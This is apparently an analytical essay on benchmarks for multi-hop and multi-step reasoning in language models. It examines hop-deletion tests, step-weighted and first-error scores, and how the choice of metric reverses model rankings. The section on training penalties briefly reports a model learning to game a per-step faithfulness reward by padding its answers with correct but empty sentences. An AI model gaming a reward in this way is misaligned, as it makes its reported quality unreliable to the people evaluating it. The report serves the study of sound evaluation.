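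The best of 25 models, o3-Pro, answered 56.0% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 and Grok-4 each answered 50.5%. These 2025 models were limited to 40 tool calls and a short context. GPT-5 had all the facts it needed for 79% of the questions, from its searches or from memory, so finding the chain of facts was only part of the difficulty.

Song and colleagues conclude that models can follow a path they are given but fail when they have to find one. Their results do not establish this, because the models didn't answer the same questions with the hints restored. Some of the chains may also be inconclusive. Two brothers can have different fathers, so the husband of Kane's brother's stepmother is probably, but not certainly, Kane's father. A model that gives an uncertain answer there is not necessarily reasoning badly.

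### Valid steps that don't support the answer

Another way to check a chain is to read what the model wrote. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) shows why checking each step is not enough. When asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, Qwen3-8B correctly identified both directors and their birth years. It wrote that the director of *Moonstruck* was born first, but then answered *Please Give*.

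Chu and colleagues call a response locally sound if the evidence and earlier steps support every step. It is globally sufficient if the working addresses the question and establishes the answer given. A response has a local-global gap if it is locally sound but not globally sufficient. Annotators labelled 2,598 responses from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B to questions from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They found 145 with this gap, which was nearly half of the 313 that were not globally sufficient:

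| What went wrong | Responses |
|---|---|
| The working established the right answer, but the model gave another | 69 |
| The working pursued something the question did not ask for | 51 |
| The working stopped before establishing the right answer | 25 |

A score that credited each valid step would give all 145 full marks for their steps. Chu and colleagues tested three automatic checkers that compare claims with the evidence, set to pass at least 95% of reliable responses. None flagged more than 11% of the responses with a gap, though the best flagged 41% of those with an unsupported step. Two other checkers, which looked at whether the working fitted the question and whether it supported the answer, each caught just over 40% of the gaps.

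Training for correct answers can make the gap more common. When Chu and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on good responses, accuracy rose, but so did the average share of responses with a gap, from 5.4% to more than 10%. Their training method, E-Closure, also rewards the model for changing its working when the question changes and changing its answer when the working changes. Models trained with it averaged 92.8% accuracy and had a gap in 6.2% of responses, still slightly more than before training.

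The gap mostly affects wrong answers. Only 28 of the 2,114 correct answers had working that was not globally sufficient. If unsupported steps are also counted, the figures imply that at least 200 correct answers (9%) had flawed working, compared with 14.5% in the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark.

This is compatible with the deletion tests, in which most correct answers on the same three data sets did not depend on any given hop. A model given all the evidence can write out a valid chain and still be able to answer without one of the hops, so a valid chain does not show that the question needs every hop.

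### Alternative routes and recalled facts

One reasonable objection to deletion tests is that a model hasn't failed at reasoning if it reaches the right answer by another sound route, and most users would be glad of a shorter one. Song and colleagues allow for this in WebDetective. One of their questions asks which compilation album includes a certain song. The intended route goes through the single on which the song first appeared, but an agent can also find the album in the band's discography. Song and colleagues count the agent as having enough knowledge if another model can answer from the pages it visited. They also give credit for combining a partial search with remembered facts.

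Recall from memory is a harder problem for the BNR. Suppose the evidence for the second of four hops is deleted, and the model remembers the missing fact and works through the other three hops from the text. It has done all four hops, but the BNR counts the second as unnecessary. This probably happens often, since *Hi-Q* reports that GPT-5 frequently supplied bridge entities that its searches had not found. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the BNR shows whether the model still answers correctly after the evidence for a hop is deleted, but cannot show whether the model used that hop internally.

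When BNR is low, a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the chain in the documents, because the model could have answered without part of it. A low BNR does not prove that the model took a shortcut. Recall can't explain all of the surviving answers, since about 42% of deletions still made no difference in tests with invented names and no false paths, where no model could have remembered the facts.

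### What to check before trusting a depth label

Before using a hop-based score, a tester should report how many questions the model can answer with no documents. The tester should repeat this check for each new model, because newer models have memorized more facts. The tester should then delete the evidence for each hop and, as a control, delete irrelevant text. If the model still answers correctly without the evidence for a hop, the tester should find out whether it recalled the missing fact or found another route through the text. If there is a shorter valid route, the tester should lower the question's hop count and still accept the answer.

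These checks need to be done separately at each depth, because the average BNR can be high even when the deepest questions are mislabelled. Of the 790 rebuilt MuSiQue questions, 116 have four hops. If each of those had an unnecessary hop, and so was really a three-hop question, the overall BNR could still be about 96%, higher than the 94.4% that Tao and colleagues measured. The number of plausible candidates should also be the same at every depth, but in CRiT-QA it varies.

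## Scores that weight or penalise by step

Accuracy at each depth forms a curve, but ranking models requires a single number. A step-based score can weight results by depth, deduct points for an early mistake, compare the steps a model took with the steps required, or measure how quickly results get worse. No published evaluation score seems to be called a "step-distance penalty". The closest term is the "step discount factor" in *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026), which is part of a formula for ranking chains of documents in a search system, not for evaluating models.

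### Weighting by depth

*Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, in which models rewrite a string of symbols up to 30 times, defines step-weighted accuracy as:

SWA = Σ wᵢ × ACC(i) / Σ wᵢ

ACC(i) is the share of strings that are correct at step i, and wᵢ is the weight given to that step. If every wᵢ is 1, the score is a plain average. If wᵢ = i and there are 30 steps, the last step counts 30 times as much as the first, and the last ten steps carry 55% of the total weight. The same formula works for questions of different depths, with ACC(i) as the accuracy on i-hop questions.

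Here are two invented models tested on one to four hops:

| % correct | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Plain average | Weighted by hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 80 | 55 | 30 | 65 | 54 |
| Model B | 75 | 68 | 60 | 53 | 64 | 60.3 |

When the weights equal the number of hops, Model A's score is (1 × 95 + 2 × 80 + 3 × 55 + 4 × 30) / 10 = 54. Model A leads Model B by one point on the plain average but trails it by 6.3 points on the weighted score.

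These weights are arbitrary, as there is no particular reason to count a four-hop question exactly four times as much as a one-hop question. Much milder weights of 1, 1.09, 1.15 and 1.19 are enough to give the two models equal scores.

Weights are easier to defend if they match the mix of questions that users ask. Suppose 40% of a company's questions need one hop, 30% need two, 20% need three and 10% need four. With these weights, A scores 76 and B scores 67.7. Each score is the percentage of the company's questions that the model would get right. B is the better choice for a company with mostly four-hop questions.

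Another option is to weight questions by measured difficulty instead of hop count. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a version in which each question's weight is inversely proportional to the share of all attempts, across all models, that solved it. A question solved in 5% of attempts counts ten times as much as one solved in half of them. Mislabelled depths can't distort this score, but the weights change whenever a new model joins the comparison. A question with a wrong answer key also looks extremely hard, so it gets a very large weight.

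### When weights can change a ranking

Suppose model A is at least as accurate as model B at every depth. The difference between their weighted scores is:

Σ wᵢ × (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

If model A scores at least as high as model B at every depth, non-negative weights can't put B ahead, because the weighted sum of A's score minus B's at each depth has no negative terms. If B is ahead at any depth, a tester can put B first by giving that depth all the weight. So the choice of weights can reverse the ranking only if each model is ahead at some depth.

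If two models both follow the p^N formula exactly and model A has the higher per-step accuracy p, then A's p^N is higher at every N. Depth weights would change the size of A's lead but not the ranking.

The curves can cross if models also fail for reasons unrelated to depth. A simple way to include such failures is:

accuracy = a × p^N

Here a is the chance that a model avoids problems that are equally likely at any depth, such as misreading the rules or writing its answer in a form the grader rejects. The curves cross where a_A × p_A^N equals a_B × p_B^N. Solving for N gives:

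N = ln(a_B / a_A) / ln(p_A / p_B)

The curves cross at a positive N only if the model with the higher p has the lower a. Suppose model C has a = 0.8 and p = 0.97, and model D has a = 1 and p = 0.93. D leads by 93% to 78% on one step, the curves cross at about 5.3 steps, and C leads by 44% to 23% on 20 steps. If C loses the missing 20% to badly formatted answers, the formatting problem causes the crossing. C already follows long chains better, and fixing the format would put it ahead at every depth.

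Curves can also cross because a model becomes less accurate at each step as chains get longer. In the first example, B keeps 88% to 91% of its accuracy with each added hop. A keeps 84% from one hop to two, 69% from two to three, and 55% from three to four.

Sánchez's audit of agents searching financial documents provides a real example. With the evidence buried among irrelevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol got 78.9% of answers right and Claude Fable 5 got 77.9%. "Weighting by hops" could mean weighting each answer or weighting each depth's average, and the two give different winners:

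| What counts in the score | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer equally | 78.9 | 77.9 |
| Every answer, weighted by its hops | 76.0 | 74.9 |
| Every depth equally | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| Every depth, weighted by its hops | 76.1 | 76.7 |

Claude leads only when scores are averaged within each depth before being combined. This averaging, rather than the extra weight on deep questions, changes the ranking because it reduces the influence of the four-hop questions. There are 17 of these among the 41 questions, and four hops is the only depth at which GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead.

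The reversal also depends on one answer. At five hops, Claude answered 15 of 21 questions correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 14. If Claude had got one more wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol would have led on all four scores. Weighting by depth makes the deepest questions count most, and there are often fewer of them, so it can make a score much noisier.

### Penalising the first error

Step weights can also penalise early mistakes by accident. In the string-rewriting task, each string is made from the previous one, so an error usually spoils every later step. If the first error comes at step k of N, equal weights leave a score of (k − 1)/N and linear weights leave k(k − 1)/(N(N + 1)). For a four-step chain, this gives:

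| First error | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with equal weights, % | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Score with linear weights, % | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |

In a four-step chain, an error at step 2 lowers the score by 75% with equal weights and by 90% with linear weights. Linear weights are meant to emphasise late steps, but they also increase the penalty for an early error, because it spoils the late steps that count most.

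*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* avoids this by judging each step against the model's own previous state, so a single error at step 2 of 4 lowers the score by 25%. Both papers call their measure "step accuracy", but their figures are not comparable.

A more direct approach is to count the steps a model completes before its first error. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, with every step spelled out. For the ten models that usually showed their working, the average share of steps completed before the first error fell from 88.8% on 5-step to 28.4% on 95-step procedures.

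This looks like a severe decline, but a constant error rate would produce most of it. If per-step accuracy is always p, the expected share of steps before the first error is:

p × (1 − p^N) / (N × (1 − p))

With p = 0.961, this comes to 89% for 5 steps and 25% for 95 steps, slightly worse than the models did. They completed about 4.4 steps of the short procedures and 27 steps of the long ones before going wrong. The fall in the score is therefore compatible with a steady error rate of about 4% per step. However, an average over ten models could hide changes in individual models. The kinds of error also changed, with wrong operands and skipped steps rising from 22.5% of first errors on the shortest procedures to 36.3% on the longest.

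The result also depends on what counts as an error. Panda and colleagues allowed each value to be off by up to 0.1%. When they allowed 1%, the share for Magistral Small rose from 51.7% to 85.1%, because many of its errors were small approximations. A rule that stops at the first error can remove most of the score because of one harmless rounding.

### First errors that agents can fix

Penalising the first error makes most sense when a model can't recover from it. Agents often can. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, scored agents by the position of the first tool call that could not be carried out, for example because it needed an identifier that the agent had not looked up yet. Their score for one run is:

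(F − 1) / T

F is the position of the first invalid call and T is the number of calls in the run. A run with no invalid calls scores 1. The final score is the average over all runs.

In one set-up, Llama 4 Maverick followed a plan that had not been checked beforehand. On 200 tasks from a test of multi-step tool use, only 10 runs had no invalid calls, and the average score was 0.15. Yet the agent completed 148 of the tasks, 138 of them after an invalid call. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 94% of tasks with both unchecked and checked plans, but it scored 0.54 with unchecked plans and 0.96 with checked ones.

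Whether the checked plan is better depends on the consequences of an invalid call. If the tool only returns an error message and the agent tries again, there may be little difference. Rezaeian and colleagues argue that the position of the first invalid call matters more when tools trigger external transactions, use scarce resources or require a person to step in.

Dividing by the number of calls can also penalise recovery and reward padding. If the third call fails and the agent stops there, the run scores 2/3, or 0.67. If the agent instead makes three more calls and fixes the problem, the score drops to 2/6, or 0.33. If it makes ten harmless look-ups before the failed call and stops after it, the score rises to 12/13, or 0.92. Rezaeian and colleagues also report final success and the share of failed runs that recover, which makes these cases easier to spot.

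*ARCHER* (2026) uses F/T and leaves out runs without an error, which can make an improved model look worse. If a model stops making late errors but still makes early ones, it fails less often, yet its score falls because its remaining errors come earlier on average. The score is useful for describing failures, but not for ranking models by itself.

### The hazard-based score

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, combine a first-error penalty with a length penalty in the Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score (HCRS). They wrote 150 maths problems and listed the necessary steps for each, between two and ten. Gemini 3 Pro then judged whether each step of a model's solution was valid. The score is out of 10:

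HCRS = max(0, 10 × V/N − P_length − P_first)

V is the number of valid steps and N is the number of steps the model wrote. The length penalty depends on r, the difference between N and the number of listed steps L, divided by L:

P_length = min(3, 4 × r × e^r)

If the solution is shorter than the list, the penalty is 1.5 times as large, still with a maximum of 3. The first-error penalty depends on t, the position of the first invalid step:

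P_first = 5 × (1 − H(t − 1)/H_max)

H is the cumulative hazard from survival analysis. The hazard at a step is the share of solutions with no earlier error that go wrong at that step, and H is the running total of these shares. Zheng and colleagues estimated H from the solutions of the 14 models they tested. First errors were most common at steps 3 to 5. A solution loses the full five points for an error at step 1 and fewer points for a later error, with no penalty after step 25.

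Suppose a problem has five listed steps. A five-step solution whose first step is wrong and whose other four are valid gets 8 points for its steps and loses 5, for a score of 3. A flawless solution scores 7 if it has either eight steps or three. Zheng and colleagues write that models may produce longer solutions with extra checking, but the length penalty still lowers their scores.

Very long solutions can avoid most of the penalties. The length penalty reaches its maximum when a solution is about 47% longer than the list, so further steps do not increase it. Extra steps can also make the first error come later. A 30-step solution to the five-step problem, with its only error at step 26, scores 6.7, more than twice the score of the five-step solution with one early error.

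Zheng and colleagues conclude that scoring only answers can overestimate how robust a model's reasoning is. They compare the best model's answer score, 5.8 out of 10, with the average combined score (70% HCRS and 30% answer accuracy), 4.36. But this compares the best model with the average model. The models answered correctly in 996 of 2,100 attempts, an average of 4.7 out of 10, so the gap between the averages is only about 0.4. The best combined score was 5.14.

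Even that gap is hard to interpret, because HCRS includes penalties and answer accuracy doesn't. The two penalties together took off roughly 2.7 to 3.2 points. A more informative result is that 66 of the 996 correct answers (6.6%) had an HCRS of 3 or less. Their working was probably poor, since a flawless solution can't score below 7.

Agreement with human markers gives only weak support for the penalties, including the first-error penalty of up to five points. Zheng and colleagues chose the formula's constants to match human scores, which already included a deduction of up to one point for an early first error. Even so, adding the penalties barely raised the correlation between Gemini's step judgments and the human scores, from 0.637 to 0.642. For a smaller model trained to imitate Gemini's judgments, the correlation rose from 0.604 to 0.633.

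Automatic judges may also be least reliable on long runs, where this penalty matters most. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well language models judge the steps of agents. On the longest quarter of runs, the judges' accuracy fell more at finding the first error than at judging individual steps. If a judge wrongly marks one early step as invalid, a first-error penalty lowers the score sharply.

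### Steps taken and steps required

The simplest way to detect wasted or missing steps is to compare the two counts, as Yadav and colleagues did when they recorded whether a model made too many hops or too few. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, use a ratio instead. Leaving out some small constants, their score is:

1 / (1 + |ln(steps taken / steps required)|)

A model scores 1 if it takes exactly the required number of steps and 0.59 if it takes twice or half as many. Because the score depends on the ratio of steps taken to steps required, two extra steps lower the score much more on a two-step problem than on a 20-step problem, which seems reasonable.

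The formula does not measure whether the steps are correct. On a four-step problem, a model that takes four wrong steps scores 1, while one that takes four correct steps and then checks each of them scores 0.59. The formula also penalises skipping half the steps no more than doubling them, although skipping a necessary step is usually more serious than repeating one.

Sahoo and colleagues applied the formula to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model for mathematics, and tried to count steps inside the network rather than written steps. For each problem, they measured how much the size of the model's hidden states changed from one layer to the next. They counted a "reasoning hop" wherever the change was at or above the 75th percentile of changes for that problem.

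This rule always selects the largest quarter of the changes, which is seven in a network with 28 layers. Sahoo and colleagues report exactly 7.00 hops both with and without chain of thought, although chain of thought raised accuracy from 58.5% to 68.5%. They interpret the identical counts as evidence that chain of thought does not make the computation deeper, but the rule would have given seven in either case.

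Since the number of steps "taken" is always seven, the score depends only on the number of steps the problem requires. With the small constants included, the score is about 0.46 for a two-step problem, 0.65 for a four-step problem and 1 for a seven-step problem, whether or not the model solves it. The score makes up 35% of the paper's overall measure of faithful reasoning. This may help explain why that measure had a weak negative correlation with correct answers (−0.21), since problems with more steps get higher scores and are probably harder.

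### Rates of decline

A rate of decline shows how much worse a model gets as chains grow. The obvious measure is the slope of a straight line fitted to its results. In the first example, model A loses about 22 points per hop and model B about 7.4.

A slope can make a bad model look robust. A model that scores 20%, 19%, 18% and 17% loses only one point per hop, although it is worse than A and B at every depth. This happens because a slope is a weighted sum with negative weights on the short chains, so improving only a model's one-hop score makes its decline steeper. The proof that weights can't reverse a consistent lead requires weights of zero or more, so it doesn't apply to slopes.

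This problem occurred in Panda and colleagues' test. Average accuracy fell by 43 points from 5 steps to 95, but Mistral 7B and Olmo 3 7B declined very little because their accuracy was close to zero from the start. A horizon avoids this problem because a model that never reaches 50% accuracy has a 50% horizon of less than one step.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) measures a decline in confidence rather than in accuracy. Its questions use made-up words arranged in a tree of categories. Each category passes its properties down to the categories below it unless an exception blocks them. The model receives new facts one at a time and is asked after each one whether a given property still applies to a given member of the tree.

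Sadhu and colleagues recorded how far the model's probability for the correct answer had moved from its level at the first answer. They then calculated how this change was related to the number of links between the new fact and the subject of the question. Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if confidence always falls as the distance grows and +1 if it always rises:

| Model | Correlation of confidence with distance |
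|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.21 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −0.18 |
| Gemma-4-12B | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | −0.01 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.07 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.13 |

Confidence fell significantly with distance in five of the nine cases. It rose for GPT-5.1 (p = 0.026), and Sadhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model gathers evidence successfully over longer chains. This evidence is weak because nine tests have about a one in five chance of producing at least one result this strong by luck.

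The correlations also don't measure how much confidence a model loses per hop, so the table can't show which model loses the most. A model that reliably loses one percentage point per hop would get −1, while a model that loses 20 points per hop on average, with a lot of variation between questions, could get −0.3.

A decline in confidence does not necessarily mean worse reasoning. Gemma-4-31B had the strongest negative correlation, but its average accuracy across the benchmark's eight combinations of task and difficulty was higher than GPT-5.1's 72.5%. Facts about unrelated branches of the tree led both models to change their answers wrongly less than 1% of the time, compared with 36% for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma-4-31B is therefore a clear exception to Sadhu and colleagues' claim that the models that stay confident along longer chains are also the ones that ignore irrelevant facts.

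### A score that peaks at two hops

A formula can also create a pattern across depths that has nothing to do with the model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, compared chains of thought from eight models with reference chains that people had selected as correct and readable. They used 1,024 science questions, with 256 at each depth from one to four hops. For seven of the eight models, the resulting Alignment Score was highest at two hops:

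| Alignment Score | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.3 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 82.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 80.0 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.8 | 81.6 | 78.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.6 | 80.7 | 78.0 | 74.8 |

To calculate the score, a separate language model looks at every pair of steps in a chain and estimates the probabilities that one step implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The entropy of these three probabilities measures how uncertain the relationship is. Wang and colleagues divide the entropies for a chain by their total, so that they add up to 1, and do the same for the reference chain. The score is:

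100 × (1 − D)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of numbers, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Wang and colleagues attribute the peak to the amount of information in each chain. A one-hop chain has only one pair of steps, so it contains no structure to compare. Longer chains have many more pairs, and a bad step affects every pair it belongs to. By their account, the score needs at least two hops to work properly, and errors accumulate in longer chains.

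This explanation does not fit the formula. If there is only one pair, dividing its entropy by the total gives 1 for both the model's chain and the reference. D would then be 0 and every one-hop chain would score 100, unless the entropy was zero. The reported one-hop averages are 75 to 82, so some other part of the calculation must be affecting them, such as the treatment of chains with different numbers of steps.

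Either way, the peak is not evidence that models reason better with two hops than with one. The score may still help to compare chains of the same depth. Its average also correlates at 0.88 with the models' results on a standard maths benchmark, though this is based on only eight models. Before comparing any such score across depths, a tester could calculate it for chains known to be equally good at each depth. Any difference between depths would then come from the formula.

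### Penalties during training

Developers also use penalties during training, often to make models write less. Unlike evaluation scores, these penalties change how the model behaves. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) spreads a penalty for long answers over the steps of a solution according to how much each step raises the model's probability for the correct answer. These steps are blocks of text of roughly equal length. One hop may span several blocks or share a block with other hops, so the number of steps is a poor measure of the number of hops.

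Some training rewards depend on the position of the first error. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that gives correct answers the full reward and incorrect answers a partial reward, which increases with the share of steps completed before the first error. Panda and colleagues measured almost the same share, but this method trains the model to increase it.

Training a model on a step-based score can expose that score's weaknesses. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded a small reasoning model for each sentence that a checking model classified as faithful to the source. The reasoning model learned to include correct sentences that added nothing new, and the researchers had to add a penalty for repetition. A benchmark that gives credit for each valid step could be exploited in the same way if developers trained models to do well on it.

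## How step-based scores change model rankings

A step-weighted score can reverse the order of two models only if each is more accurate than the other at some depth. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, from April 2025, scores 35 models on one task in three ways, which gives enough results to see when such reversals happen.

### Three scores for the same runs

In Turing Machine Bench, the model gets a queue of symbols and a rule for each symbol. At each step, it reads the first symbol, adds the symbols from that symbol's rule to the end of the queue, and deletes the first two symbols. In one example, the queue starts as B A E E C and the rules for B and E both add a D, so the next two queues are E E C D and C D D. The model has to write out the queue after every step until fewer than two symbols are left or it has done 30 steps.

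The researchers generated 100 of these puzzles. They report step accuracy averaged with equal weights (the uniform score) and with linear weights (the linear score), and a pass rate, which is the share of runs with no error at all. Here are the six best models, followed by two pairs that change places:

| Model | Uniform score | Linear score | Pass rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.6 | 96.2 | 94 |
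| Grok 3 (beta) | 94.6 | 92.4 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.4 | 84.9 | 82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.1 | 78.1 | 69 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 69.1 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.2 | 63.8 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.7 | 45.7 | 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.7 | 46.8 | 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 18.4 | 10 |
| o3-mini | 37.1 | 30.5 | 7 |

The top six models are in the same order on all three scores, but the gaps between them change. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads DeepSeek-R1 by 24 points on the uniform score, 32 on the linear score and 49 on the pass rate. A run that goes wrong at step 29 still gets nearly full credit on the uniform score but adds nothing to the pass rate.

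Further down the rankings, the choice of score matters more. GPT-4.1 leads Qwen3-30B-A3B on the uniform score and the pass rate but falls just behind on the linear score. Gemini 1.5 Pro leads o3-mini by 3 points with uniform weights and trails it by 12 with linear weights. Among the 35 models, o3-mini ranks 15th on the uniform score, 11th on the linear score, and joint 20th on the pass rate.

### Why these models change places

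The ratio of the linear score to the uniform score shows where a model's correct steps fall. The average position of a correct step is about 7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and about 13 for o3-mini, compared with 15.5 for a model that gets every step right. Gemini and o3-mini get a similar number of steps right, but Gemini's are mostly early, while o3-mini's are spread over the whole run.

Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse faster than a constant error rate predicts, and o3-mini got worse more slowly. If each model made errors at the constant rate that fits its uniform score, the linear scores would be about 28 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 24 for o3-mini, so Gemini would still be ahead. The actual scores were 18.4 for Gemini and 30.5 for o3-mini. The same calculation gives about 48 for GPT-4.1 and 46 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, much closer to their actual scores of 45.7 and 46.8.

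A model with a high score under linear weights may be good at continuing for many steps, good at copying long strings, or both, because late steps usually involve copying a longer string. Each step deletes two symbols from the queue and adds between one and five, so a queue that starts with nine symbols could grow to 99 by step 30.

Low pass rates can also be misleading because 11 of the 100 puzzles halt before step 30, so a model can reach a pass rate of 11% without completing a full-length run. Some of Qwen3-8B's error-free runs must have been on these short puzzles. Its pass rate is 8%, but its uniform score is 7.2 and its linear score is 4.4. If all of its error-free runs had lasted 30 steps, its accuracy at every step would have been at least 8%, and both scores would have been at least 8. Gemini 1.5 Pro's linear score is also too low for more than about three of its ten error-free runs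 to have been full length, so its three-point lead over o3-mini on the pass rate is weak evidence that it handles long chains better.

The test is too easy to rank newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the top of the table, made an error in only six of its 100 runs, so a better model could improve on it only slightly. The researchers also ran this model on ten puzzles with a limit of 1,000 steps, and its first error came anywhere from step 16 to step 683. A constant error rate of about one in 230 steps would typically produce a range this wide over ten runs, so the range need not mean that some puzzles were harder than others. Because chance alone can produce this much variation, ten runs are too few to measure a model's horizon with any precision.

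Deleting more symbols at each step also makes the test harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance held steady with up to nine deletions, began to decline at about ten, and approached zero beyond 15. But this makes each step harder without adding steps, so a ranking based on it would not measure how well models handle longer chains of steps.

### A strong maths model with a low pass rate

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a demanding American school maths competition, o3-mini scored 87.3%, second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 92.0%. But it completed just 7% of the puzzles without an error, while GPT-4.1, which scored 48.1% on AIME, completed 26%. The two DeepSeek models also switched places. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, beat DeepSeek-V3 on AIME by 79.8% to 52.0%, but its pass rate was 45%, compared with 82% for V3.

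The paper nevertheless reports a strong link between its test and ordinary benchmarks. Across 12 models, the pass rate and the average score on three benchmarks (AIME, MATH500 and the science test GPQA Diamond) had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

The correlation of 0.88 depends heavily on which models the researchers included. They left out 23 of the 35 models in the paper's results table, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and all the Qwen3 models. Recalculating with all 35 gives a correlation of about 0.52, and the 23 omitted models alone give about 0.31. Many of those 23 have pass rates close to zero, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Even so, the evidence that this test predicts performance on real reasoning tasks is much weaker than 0.88 suggests.

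The reversals may occur because competition maths and following a simple rule 30 times require different abilities. Solving a maths problem depends on finding a good approach, and the solver can often check the result or try again. The queue task doesn't require finding an approach, but one mistake usually makes every later step wrong.

Another possible reason is that some models never wrote a complete answer in the right format. The models run on the researchers' own machines could write at most 16,384 tokens, and a reasoning model can use up much of that before it starts its answer. The researchers set limits for models such as o3-mini according to each company's interface, but the paper does not give the numbers. They also noted that some models produced very long responses because they repeated themselves.

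Another possible problem is that the worked example in the published prompt jumps from step 1 to step 4. If the models saw it in that form, some may have copied the format and skipped steps the grader checked for.

The Qwen3 results are hard to explain by reasoning failures alone. Qwen3-32B scored 70% on AIME but only 10.5 on the uniform score, while the older Qwen2.5-32B scored 10% on AIME and 18.2 on the uniform score. Unless Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose in later steps, its two weighted scores imply that no more than about a quarter of its runs were still correct at step 5. A model that can solve most AIME problems seems unlikely to fail so often at applying a two-line rule five times. In the table, a response that ran out of tokens or that the grader could not read would look the same as a wrong answer.

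The evidence for o3-mini is less clear. All three of its scores would result if just over half of its runs failed immediately and most of the others went wrong around step 23. Other patterns would also fit, but missing and cut-off answers would produce this one more naturally than small errors adding up would.

The researchers could test why o3-mini ranks low by reporting how many responses hit the token limit or had missing steps, then rerunning those cases with a higher limit. If o3-mini's pass rate rose sharply, its low rank would reflect the test's settings. If it stayed near 7%, o3-mini would be a good example of a model that scores well in maths but tracks state poorly.

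The researchers also replaced the puzzles' letters with digits, Greek letters or special characters. The rules worked the same way, but most of the models they tested did better with some symbol sets than with others. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored high with all four sets. The order of two models with similar scores may therefore depend on which symbols the tester picks.

Test settings matter just as much for current models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores on a set of interactive puzzles in which an agent has to work out the rules and goals for itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model keep notes from one turn to the next, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its internal reasoning between turns. The runs also used different reasoning-effort settings, though the lower score came from the higher setting. The 37-point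 difference is larger than most differences between leading models, so a ranking means little unless every model had a suitable set-up.

### When a change of rank is noise

Even with perfect settings, two models may swap ranks by chance. The standard error is the usual measure of this variation in scores, and is roughly how far a score would typically move with a new sample of questions.

With 100 puzzles, the standard error of the difference between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-30B-A3B is probably about five points. GPT-4.1 leads by 2.0 points on the uniform score, and Qwen leads by 1.1 points on the linear score. Both leads are much smaller than the standard error, so either model could be better on either score, and we can learn almost nothing from the swap in their ranking.

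In the other swap, Gemini 1.5 Pro leads o3-mini by 3.2 points on the uniform score, which could easily be chance. On the linear score, o3-mini leads by 12.1 points, and the standard error of that difference is at most about six points, whatever the individual runs looked like. The evidence therefore supports o3-mini being more accurate on late steps, but not Gemini 1.5 Pro being better overall.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen attempted the same 100 puzzles, so whether GPT-4.1's ten-point lead on the pass rate could easily be chance depends on how many puzzles both models solved. If GPT-4.1 solved all 16 that Qwen solved and ten more, a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in 500. If they solved none of the same puzzles, it would arise about one time in six. Readers need the results for each puzzle, not just the totals, to calculate this.

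A tester comparing two models needs a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. Comparing the models' separate error bars by eye is not a good substitute, because overlapping intervals do not show that the models are equally good. If two 95% intervals are equally wide and only just touch, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

A ranking can also depend on how the tester summarises a curve. On the grid task in the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark, DeepSeek's chat model beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.6 points on average accuracy, but Claude had the slightly higher fitted per-step accuracy. The reason is that fitting p gives extra weight to long chains. The best-fitting p is the one for which these weighted differences cancel out:

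Σ N × (C_N − T × p^N) / (1 − p^N) = 0

C_N is the number of correct answers at depth N, and T is the number of trials at each depth, here 40. When p is about 0.93, an extra correct answer at 50 steps counts about three times as much as one at five steps. This weighting favours Claude, the only one of the two models to solve any 50-step puzzles.

Weighting average accuracy by depth has the same effect and puts Claude ahead, 13.6% to 11.0%. But the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points for both the plain and the weighted averages, so neither lead is convincing. The fitted values of p correspond to 50% horizons of 9.4 and 8.8 steps, a difference few users would notice.

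### Reporting ranks with their uncertainty

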